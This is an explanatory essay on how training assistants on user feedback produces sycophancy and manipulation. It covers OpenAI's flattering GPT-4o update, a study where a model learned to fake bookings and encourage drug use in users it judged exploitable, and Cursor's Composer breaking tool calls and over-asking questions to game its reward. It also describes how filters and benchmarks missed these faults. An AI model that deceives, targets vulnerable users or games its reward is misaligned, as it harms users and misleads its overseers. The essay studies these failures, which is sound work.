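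OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the version that remained in use. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than further training does. GPT-4o stayed the default model until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Their reporting cannot establish how many of these crises the chatbot caused, and some began before the April update, but it suggests that withdrawing HH did not deal with the most serious risks.

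### What OpenAI promised and how it tested GPT-5

After the incident, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, could now block a release. It promised to act on qualitative warnings even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release. Because it had not announced the April update in advance, it promised to explain even subtle changes in future.

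In its short account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This might help if people tire of flattery. But users had returned to HH more often, so a developer who measured long-term satisfaction by return visits could repeat the mistake. Asking people weeks later whether the advice had been useful would be a better test, though slower and more expensive.

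OpenAI published sycophancy results when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. On a fixed set of conversations chosen because they might provoke flattery, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI did not say how common it was with GPT-4o.

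These are large improvements, but the training and the test may again have shared a fault. To make GPT-5 less sycophantic, OpenAI scored its responses for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal. If a similar scoring method produced the test results, the model may have learned to avoid the flattery that the method detects while keeping subtler forms. OpenAI does not say in the system card how similar the scoring was in training and testing.

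Evidence from outside the company is limited. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a test by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but that it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, notes that it is still largely unclear how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users. In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance to its standard safety evaluations, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

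User preferences continued to influence ChatGPT through GPT-5's router, a program that chooses which model answers each request. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included users' preferences and measured correctness. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can remove thumb ratings from the reward signal and still favour flattering models if it chooses between candidates by how much people use them.

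### A habit that outlasted its reward

OpenAI had also promised users a choice of personalities, and training for a playful "Nerdy" one caused another fault. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The cause was a reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, rather than users' ratings. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

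ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was harmless, but it shows how a fault can spread beyond the setting where training rewarded it. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. As creature words became more common during training in responses written with the Nerdy instructions, they also became more common in responses written without them, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI then reused some of the models' answers as examples for later training, which taught the models the habit again.

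Staff and users noticed the models' use of creature words such as "goblin" before any test detected it. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, complaints about an overfamiliar tone led OpenAI to look for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include it. Use of the word had risen by 175% since the launch, but the increase did not seem alarming. OpenAI found the cause only after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, when it traced the creature words to the Nerdy personality and compared how its reward signals scored answers with and without them.

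OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training. It picked up the habit of using these words even though it never offered the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding assistant, Codex. A rollback would not have fixed this, because the fault was also in the next model's training data.

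### The release that OpenAI cancelled

By September 2026, OpenAI gave behaviour tests more weight in its decisions. Its *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as people intend, that could block even internal use of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deceiving users about coding work and about a broken search tool. No heading in its alignment chapter mentions sycophancy, although OpenAI may have tested for it under another name.

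On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, The Wall Street Journal) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had become worse in two respects: it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

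OpenAI gave up a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before launch, which is the best evidence that it has kept its promise to let behaviour block a release. But this decision was easier in one respect than the one in April 2025, because Astra had done badly on tests designed to measure its faults, whereas the testers of HH had little more than an impression to set against good results. It is unclear whether OpenAI would now cancel a popular update because experienced staff felt something was slightly off.

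On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI also proposed checks during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs before continuing them. Such checks could catch a bad reward signal before it shapes the finished model.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again has a section on deception, one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse.

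## Simulated users and a model that learned whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a model on feedback from simulated users. Neither the troll benchmark nor the experiments with poisoned ratings repeated the training, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. The model trained on simulated users learned to lie and to encourage drug use to get good ratings. When only a few users rewarded this behavior, the model could learn to limit it to them.

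### One round of the loop

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and a second language model estimated what rating from 1 to 10 each user would give. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They derived the labels from ratings because language models playing users were very bad at following instructions to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally. They then trained the model on the labelled conversations with KTO and used the updated model in the next round.

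Keeping only the best- and worst-rated conversations gives rare behaviour a large influence. Suppose the model lies in 2% of 160 conversations, or about three, and users like the lies better than anything else. All three are then among the ten best-rated conversations, so lies make up about 30% of the thumbs-up examples. This helps explain why harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model was almost entirely harmless at first and KTO can only reinforce answers the model produces.

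Training continued until ratings stopped rising. The researchers then tested the version with the highest ratings, the one a developer would probably release.

### What the model learned in each setting

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 opening situations across four settings. In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as gambling, theft or violence, and preferred the chatbot to approve of it. The trained model told a chef who was recovering from addiction and nervous about a critic's visit that a small amount of heroin was a great idea. In the political setting, users hinted at their views and preferred agreement, and the model learned to endorse even extreme opinions.

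In the advice setting, simulated users were unsure whether to do something risky. Those who then went ahead reported enjoying it, which tended to raise the ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks. For example, it encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. In the booking setting, the model tried to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking software always failed.

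The table shows the average rating out of 10 that each group of simulated users gave the original model and five trained ones. "Exploitable" users are those who reward harmful answers.

| Model | Therapy, exploitable users | Therapy, other users | Booking | Advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.30 | 6.79 | 2.91 | 8.35 | 6.76 |
| Trained on therapy, all users exploitable | 8.61 | 1.42 | 4.62 | 8.00 | 9.56 |
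| Trained on therapy, 2% exploitable | 6.50 | 7.14 | 2.89 | 8.23 | 6.60 |
| Trained on booking | 3.87 | 6.33 | 8.28 | 8.37 | 6.93 |
| Trained on advice | 5.66 | 7.14 | 7.68 | 9.50 | 6.36 |
| Trained on politics | 4.54 | 6.42 | 2.46 | 8.41 | 9.62 |

Some harmful behaviors spread to settings outside the training. The model trained on advice also lied consistently about bookings, and its booking rating rose from 2.91 to 7.68.

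### The table that nobody had reserved

One simulated customer wanted a table for two at a rooftop restaurant to celebrate an anniversary. The model called the reservation system and received an error message and an instruction not to give false information. The customer could see only the chat. The trained model told the customer that it had booked the table for Friday at 7:30 pm and wished the couple a lovely evening.

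The customer's rating makes sense given what they could see. An honest report of an error would disappoint them, while a confirmation is what they asked for. They would discover the lie only at the restaurant, long after the rating had entered the training data. Training on such ratings raised the average from 2.91 to 8.28.

Almost anyone would reward a false booking confirmation, whereas only some people would reward a harmful answer in therapy. Outlier detection could not have helped, because the users were honest, as they were with ChatGPT's flattery. A developer could have caught the false confirmation by comparing the model's message with the booking software's record, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

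### Learning to recognise the 2%

Many people who ask a therapy chatbot about an addiction want help resisting it. The researchers therefore reran the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Exploitable users still rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the addiction, but everyone else preferred to be talked out of it. The model also received notes about each user, like those a chatbot's memory might contain. The notes described exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

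Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and treated the rest appropriately. In one comparison, the researchers gave it two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as open to feedback, the model praised his honesty and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When the notes described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, the model told him that his staff should be more fearful and his wife more submissive.

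A developer who watched the average rating would have seen a modest improvement. With 2% of users exploitable, the averages in the table combine to

- 0.98 × 6.79 + 0.02 × 4.30 = 6.74 before training
- 0.98 × 7.14 + 0.02 × 6.50 = 7.13 after training

Almost nine-tenths of the increase came from users whom the model treated well.

The same ratings show why the model had to be selective. Training on exploitable users alone raised their rating by 4.31 points but lowered the other users' rating by 5.37. If those are the stakes, a harmful answer raises the expected rating only when

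4.31 · p > 5.37 · (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the user is exploitable. This means that p must be just over 55%. If half of all users are exploitable, a weak hint is enough. If only 2% are, the model needs a clue that is about 60 times as common among exploitable users as among the others. A note that calls someone gullible can easily be that strong.

Reviewers of the paper worried that such notes made the task too easy, so the researchers tried other clues. The model learned even faster when the only difference in the notes was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. It also learned without any notes when the two groups' opening messages differed fairly clearly. When the differences were subtler, it struggled to distinguish the two groups after one message but did better after a second. In tests with subtle differences or identical openings, about 75% of conversations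 with exploitable users and 20% of those with other users were harmful.

These follow-up tests only partly address the reviewers' worry, because half of the users in them were exploitable. If far fewer users were exploitable, the model would have less reason to act on a weak clue, and the researchers expect the 75% and 20% figures to depend on that number.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, argues that the number of exploitable users matters more than their share. This fits what Souly and colleagues found for poisoned documents. If so, vulnerable people would be no safer on a larger service, where their ratings are diluted. According to the post, the model treated exploitable users about equally badly whatever their share. However, exploitable users rated the model from the 2% experiment at 6.50,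 well below the 8.61 they gave the model trained only on them, so it may have been less consistent in telling them what they wanted to hear.

The result resembles a backdoor triggered by a description of the user, but ordinary training on ratings produced it without anyone planting it.

### Adding safety data

The first defence was to mix in examples of safe behaviour from two public collections, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's SafeRLHF. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they reduced the harm only slightly in some settings and hardly at all in the therapy setting.

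Williams and colleagues do not fully explain why. One reason is probably that few of the safety examples concern a dependent user who wants permission to gamble, so the model can fit them by being safe everywhere else. Honest ratings fail to dilute an attack for the same reason.

### Vetoing bad conversations

The second defence used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions:

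- a generic instruction to identify harmful answers
- a long list of principles, similar to a constitution
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
- the generic instruction again, but with vetoed conversations added to the thumbs-down examples instead of discarded

The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and the benefits of the harm score and the extra thumbs-down examples did not add up when the two were combined. The researchers had expected much better results, and found that the vetoes failed in two ways.

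In therapy and politics, GPT-4o-mini recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations. The model being trained then learned from the borderline ones that remained. For instance, a truck driver who smoked to stay awake asked whether smoking might be a necessary tool for the job. The model agreed that it was and promised not to lecture him, and GPT-4o-mini did not remove the conversation.

Suppose the filter removes everything with a harm score above 2. Among the answers that pass, users prefer one that scores 1.9 to one that scores 1.2, so training makes the model more indulgent. In the next round, more of its answers score above 2. The filter removes those too, but training on the remaining pairs still makes the model more indulgent. According to the blog post, the share of vetoed therapy conversations eventually reached almost 100%.

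So the filter failed to protect the training data, but its veto rate could have served as an alarm. A developer who saw it climb from round to round would know the model was getting worse and could stop training. The filter could also block most of the overt answers before users saw them.

In the booking and advice settings, GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognise the harm. For booking, the researchers let GPT-4o-mini see the failed software call and told it that hiding errors from users was deception. This stopped the model from learning to claim false bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead. One customer wanted a weekend pass for a film festival and had mentioned a worry about subtitles. After the ticket search failed, the model did not mention the error, but agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first.

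The veto kept the lies out of training, but users still gave low ratings to answers that admitted an error. The best-rated answers left were those that avoided the subject of the error, and talking the customer out of the purchase was one way to do that. Each sentence looked like reasonable advice, which made the deception hard to spot. The test may have made it unusually easy to talk customers out of buying, because many of the simulated customers had begun by mentioning a doubt that the model could build on.

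In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the research, Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole, in which each detector that removes one kind of manipulation leaves room for a subtler one. The steering was arguably worse than the lie in one respect, because a customer with a false confirmation eventually finds out, but one who decides to stay at home may never learn that the booking system was down.

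An audience member asked whether a developer could identify exploitable users and leave out their ratings. Carroll found the idea interesting but had not worked it out. It might help in therapy, where a filter like Ju and colleagues' could detect the few people who reward answers that most others dislike. But if the filter's own model had access to the notes about each user, it might learn to predict those unusual ratings and then treat them as reliable. Leaving out exploitable users would not help with booking, where everyone is exploitable.

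### Why standard tests showed so little

The researchers gave the trained models three public tests. The first measures how much a model's accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much the model's feedback on a piece of work changes when the user says, for example, that they like it. The third measures how often at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

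| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The model that lied about bookings scored the same as the original. The one that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better, and the one with added safety data scored much better, although it was still harmful in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

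The tests did not include the situations in which the models had learned to misbehave, such as a failed booking or a note about a gullible user. A commenter on the blog post asked whether developers could run such tests with each user's stored notes included. The researchers replied that this would be affordable and would probably reveal some, but not all, of the harmful behaviour.

Using a language model to judge conversations like those in training worked well when the harm was overt, as in therapy and politics. Only the developer has access to such conversations, so an outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation and a sample large enough to include some of the 2%.

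The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% exploitable users to write out its reasoning before each answer. The reasoning usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, they included a note that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, and only one of 20 answers advised against it. In a few cases, the written reasoning described exploiting the user's dependence, which an auditor could hardly miss. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The frequent appeals to the user's welfare could also mislead an automatic reviewer that looked only for hostile intentions.

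When the researchers gave this model no notes about the user, it strongly advised against methamphetamine. Adding two lines that described the user as dependent on the chatbot reversed the advice. Deleting those lines would probably have protected that user, at least until similar clues appeared in the conversation. But the fault would have stayed in the shared weights. Someone who believes everything a chatbot tells them also has little reason to delete its notes.

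### How far the results apply to real assistants

The most obvious objection is that the researchers built the harmful incentives into the experiment. They told the language model rating the therapy answers that exploitable users wanted approval for overspending, drinking or other temptations. The booking software never worked, and risky choices always turned out to be enjoyable. Unsurprisingly, a model trained on these ratings learned to do what they rewarded.

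Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, and they say that measuring how often it happens would require experiments in real use. They add that the result was not guaranteed, since the model's safety training opposed the behaviour and the training method could find it only by chance. This reply is convincing for the basic result, but it does not show how often commercial assistants behave this way. The failures of the vetoes and the public tests are more informative, because the researchers had tried to make the vetoes work.

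They use the 2% result to defend the simulated users. If a model can learn to target a tiny minority, the simulation needs to be realistic only for that minority, and a few people plausibly do reward validation of harmful plans. Testing this on real people would have been expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to justify ethically. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF taught models to mislead real people judging their answers, though the stakes were much lower.

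Some evidence also comes from released products. Training on hearts from Meta's users made an assistant say goodbye too often, and thumb ratings probably contributed to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. Neither case showed a model treating vulnerable users differently. Williams and colleagues note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm involved companies known to train on user feedback or engagement. They suggest such training could be the cause, but a few cases can't establish that.

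The 8-billion-parameter model is small, but harmful behaviour also increased in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, even though the researchers had spent less effort tuning the settings for them. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model. Commercial assistants are far more capable, which could make them better at recognising vulnerable users and also at resisting harmful requests. The researchers expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. But when they tried to train over conversations of up to ten turns, training was unstable and harm was not significantly higher than with one or two turns.

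### Asking for feedback after the outcome

The false booking earned a good rating because the customer rated it too early. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to delay the rating without waiting for real events. In this method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what happens after the user acts on the assistant's advice. The person or program giving feedback sees this simulated outcome before giving a rating.

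The main experiment used a shopping assistant that could see each product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. Customers who bought nothing received a utility of 0, and those who bought an unsuitable product received −1. For a suitable purchase, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough received 0.8.

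Suppose that a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and that none of the available ones has it. An honest assistant says so, the customer buys nothing, and the utility is 0. A dishonest one persuades the customer that there is a 90% chance that a certain model is suitable and worth 0.8. Straight after the conversation, the customer expects a utility of

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.62

and rates the assistant well. The actual utility is −1. Immediate feedback therefore favours the lie by 0.62 to 0, while feedback after the outcome favours honesty by 0 to −1.

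According to Liang and colleagues, immediate feedback depends on what the user believes will happen, which the assistant can change by what it says, while the simulated outcome comes from a separate prediction that does not use the assistant's claims. The simulation may be wrong, but the assistant can't improve its score by persuading the user of something false.

They trained Llama-2-7B, an open model, and used a larger language model to play the customers. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while average utility fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction and utility both rose, and utility became positive. The hindsight method also did better in restaurant recommendations and course advice. In an online study with real participants, it improved their satisfaction and the objective results of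 their choices.

This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, at least when the outcome is easy to check, such as whether a television has 8K resolution or whether a reservation exists. The outcome of a conversation about addiction may take months to appear, and simulating it would be much less certain.

A short delay before collecting feedback can even make things worse. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, users gave their later ratings after they had acted and enjoyed the risk, but before they had suffered any harm. The transplant patient was delighted to have skipped a dose, so feedback collected the next day would have rewarded the advice. A developer therefore has to choose a delay long enough for the likely harm to appear.

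Hindsight would also be less effective against steering than against lying. The couple with the false restaurant booking would find out at the door, but the film fan who gave up on the festival would have no bad outcome to report. On Liang and colleagues' scale, the fan would get 0, the same as someone who had been truthfully told that nothing suitable was available. To penalise the steering, the simulation would have to show what the fan missed, for example that the ticket system was working again an hour later and the festival still had passes.

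## Cursor's coding assistant, retrained on users' reactions every five hours

Programmers often find out within minutes whether an assistant's code runs, so their reactions should be a better guide to quality than a thumbs-up for a pleasant answer. Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, uses these reactions to retrain Composer, its coding model, which reads and edits a user's files and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release a newly trained version as often as every five hours, and described two faults that Composer had learned during this training. This is the company's own account, and nobody outside Cursor has checked it.

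### How the loop works

Coding models usually learn by working on tasks in simulated environments. These can copy a programmer's computer quite closely, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. Training on real use avoids that problem.

In each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor converts billions of tokens (pieces of words) from these interactions into rewards and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. It then runs the new version through several test suites, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' work. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting reactions to it.

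Jackson and colleagues do not publish the full reward. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two signals that Cursor uses to judge its assistant's work in A/B tests. One is the "Keep Rate", the share of the assistant's code changes that remain in the user's codebase after a fixed time. The other comes from a language model that reads users' replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report.

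### Why the data should come from the current version

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion is worth on average

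0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. After the update that made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate, the number of accepted suggestions was therefore almost unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The benefit was that programmers had fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore.

The training method uses a sample of the model's current behavior to estimate how a small change in the weights would affect the average reward. Once the weights change, that sample no longer reflects how the model behaves. Suppose 40% of Composer's answers contain long explanations, users dislike most of them, and one update cuts the share to 10%. The remaining explanations may be the ones people need. If Cursor trained on the old answers again, most of the long explanations in the data would still be unwanted, and training would remove the useful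 ones too.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues warn of this kind of overshoot. Retraining every five hours lets them train almost entirely on reactions to the current version of the assistant, but the rewards are still so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress.

### Small gains in a live test

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If the 2.28% is a relative change and half of all edits stayed in the codebase before, the new share would be 51.1%. Faster responses may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

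Measuring a small change in how much code persists takes careful statistics. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared how long code by people and by AI agents lasted in 215 open-source projects. When the analyses treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 showed that code by Devin, an agent that works largely unsupervised, was modified sooner than human code. Only three did when the analyses accounted for lines in the same project changing together. Cursor has far more data, but edits by the same user or in the same codebase are not independent either.

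### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, and some of these are invalid, for example because the model names a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, so Composer never received a negative reward for them and learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose that success earns +1 and failure −1. An honest attempt with a chance of success p is worth on average

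p · (+1) + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

while a discarded attempt is worth 0. Breaking the call therefore pays whenever p is below one half.

Training can reinforce behaviour that is missing from the data because probabilities must add up to 1. When training makes failed attempts less probable, everything else becomes more probable, including broken calls. Reinforcing successful attempts makes broken calls less probable, but on hard tasks there are too few successes to offset the increase.

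For example, suppose that 60 of 100 tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and 40 are hard, with a 30% chance, and that a broken call ends the attempt.

| What the model does | Tasks completed | Success rate in the data Cursor keeps | Average reward if broken calls are discarded | Average reward if they count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every task | 66 | 66% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
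| Breaks the call on hard tasks | 54 | 90% | 0.48 | 0.08 |

Discarding the broken calls makes the worse model look much better. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples, each worth −1, so a genuine attempt has a higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of success.

Screening users would not have revealed the problem. People whose tasks failed had good reason to be dissatisfied, but Cursor's software discarded those examples before their reactions could count. The rule that discarded them was itself a filter, presumably meant to keep useless examples out of the data. If a filter reliably ignores some kind of output, the model can avoid bad rewards by producing it.

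Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) discusses a similar choice in simulated training, where some developers leave out attempts that exceed a length limit. One earlier study found that the model's outputs grew too quickly when these attempts were left out, although another found some benefits. Cursor saw no advantage in leaving them out at small scale, so it kept them.

Counting failures correctly may not be enough on long tasks because, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, one failed tool call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward. Cursor therefore also trained this later model on individual mistakes. It inserted a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to respond the same way without the hint.

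### Clarifying questions

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. At one point, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written.

Clarifying questions are often a good idea. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions with coding assistants, including Cursor's. In 27% of the problems that users objected to, the assistant had misread what they wanted, and in 44% of those cases the request had left out something important. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Someone who read one of Composer's conversations would probably have seen a careful assistant, because the fault was visible only in how often it asked questions across many conversations.

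Tab's reward favors making a suggestion over staying silent once the suggestion is likely enough to succeed. Jackson and colleagues write that under Composer's reward the incentive to hold back "never reverses", and that the editing rate would have fallen sharply if they had not intervened. They attribute this to a quirk in the reward function but do not describe it.

One way this could happen is if the software scored each edit relative to the average edit and gave questions a score of zero. Suppose users make 100 requests of each of four kinds, and would keep 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the edits, respectively. The average is 60%, so the two riskier kinds score below zero and the model starts asking questions instead. The average for the remaining edits is then 80%, so the 70% kind scores below zero too.

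| Kinds of request that the model still edits | Edits made | Share kept | Edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| The two safest | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| Only the safest | 100 | 90% | 90 |

In this example, the share of edits that users keep rises steadily while the model becomes less useful, so Cursor's A/B result for persistent edits can't rule out such a fault by itself. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether they ran the test before or after they fixed the problem with the questions. They noticed the falling editing rate through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

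### What fast checks can catch

Cursor's tests before release might have missed the excess questions. Besides CursorBench, Cursor has smaller tests for ambiguous requests, interruptions and "eager editing", where the model changes code when it should only answer a question. A model that had almost stopped editing could do very well on the eager editing test. Counting edits in live use is cruder, but it would reveal the drop in editing without anyone judging whether each question was reasonable.

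Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that live comparisons catch answers that an automatic grader marks correct but that feel worse to a programmer. Cursor tracks several measures and looks for consistent movement across them, which is a sensible defence against a fault that improves one measure, such as the share of edits kept, while worsening another, such as the number of edits.

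Cursor also has automatic alerts for tool errors. According to Heule and Katz, these compare the error rate with what is normal for each tool and each model, so a sudden rise in broken calls should trigger an alert. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether they discovered Composer's broken calls through these alerts.

Slow changes are harder to catch. A five-hour cycle allows about 34 releases a week. If each version scored 0.1 points lower than the last, and the tests could detect only drops of at least one point, every version would pass when compared with its predecessor, but the model would lose 3.4 points in a week. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

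### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because a model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects and scores reactions. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with, since people trying to get work done will object, and each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. In simulated training, they write, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score.

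Their own examples only partly support this. Users' dissatisfaction with broken calls could not correct the model while the software was discarding that feedback, and it was monitoring that revealed the excess questions. Monitoring can also expose cheating in simulations, where there are no users to complain. Using monitoring software, Cursor found that Composer 2.5 had solved some practice tasks by recovering deleted code from leftover files.

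Programmers pushed back after about 46% of prompts in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied. Tang and colleagues found that 23% of the problems users raised involved an assistant misreporting its own work, for instance by claiming success too early. Some false reports are therefore easier to spot than the false booking confirmations in the experiment with simulated users. But Tang and colleagues counted only problems that users mentioned, so their figures exclude any that went unnoticed.

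Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count the failures that go unnoticed. They had a language model examine 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it found a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. When newer models answered a sample of the same requests, they failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. The share of failures that are invisible is probably lower for Cursor, because programmers can run the code, and the Keep Rate can register a failure even if nobody complains.

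Security flaws are a better test of Cursor's claim, because code can work and still be unsafe. Baumann and colleagues used a program to scan the code that users committed (saved to their projects) for known kinds of vulnerability. They compared sessions in which people and agents both wrote code with sessions in which agents wrote more than 99% of it.

| | People and agent | Almost all agent |
|---|---|---|
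| Share of the agent's code that users committed | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Prompts after which users pushed back (Claude Code only) | about 46% | about 46% |
| New vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Users kept more of the agent's code in the sessions with about three times as many vulnerabilities per line, and they complained just as often as in the other sessions. A reward based on kept code and complaints would have favoured the less secure code. Baumann and colleagues suggest that users may have kept more because they checked less. If so, an assistant's reward could rise as people came to trust it, even if its work did not improve. However, the two kinds of session may have involved different tasks. The users were also volunteers who mostly used Claude Code, so the figures do not measure Composer's security.

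Other faults take months to matter, whereas Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that did not. The projects that adopted it produced code much faster at first, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from code-checking software rose by 30% and the code's complexity by 42%, and both stayed high. Much of this was because the projects grew, but complexity was still about 9% higher after allowing for size. A programmer's immediate reaction to an edit is unlikely to reflect such problems. The study does not show that retraining makes code more complex, because these projects adopted Cursor before it began retraining Composer on live use.

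Relying on an assistant may also make its faults harder to notice. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that made them write it themselves. Students who used the agent completed the task more accurately but understood their code substantially less.

Cursor's claim is therefore most convincing for faults that quickly disrupt a user's work. Jackson and colleagues do not estimate how many other faults they missed. To find out, Cursor could ask experts to review a random sample of the edits that users kept without complaint.

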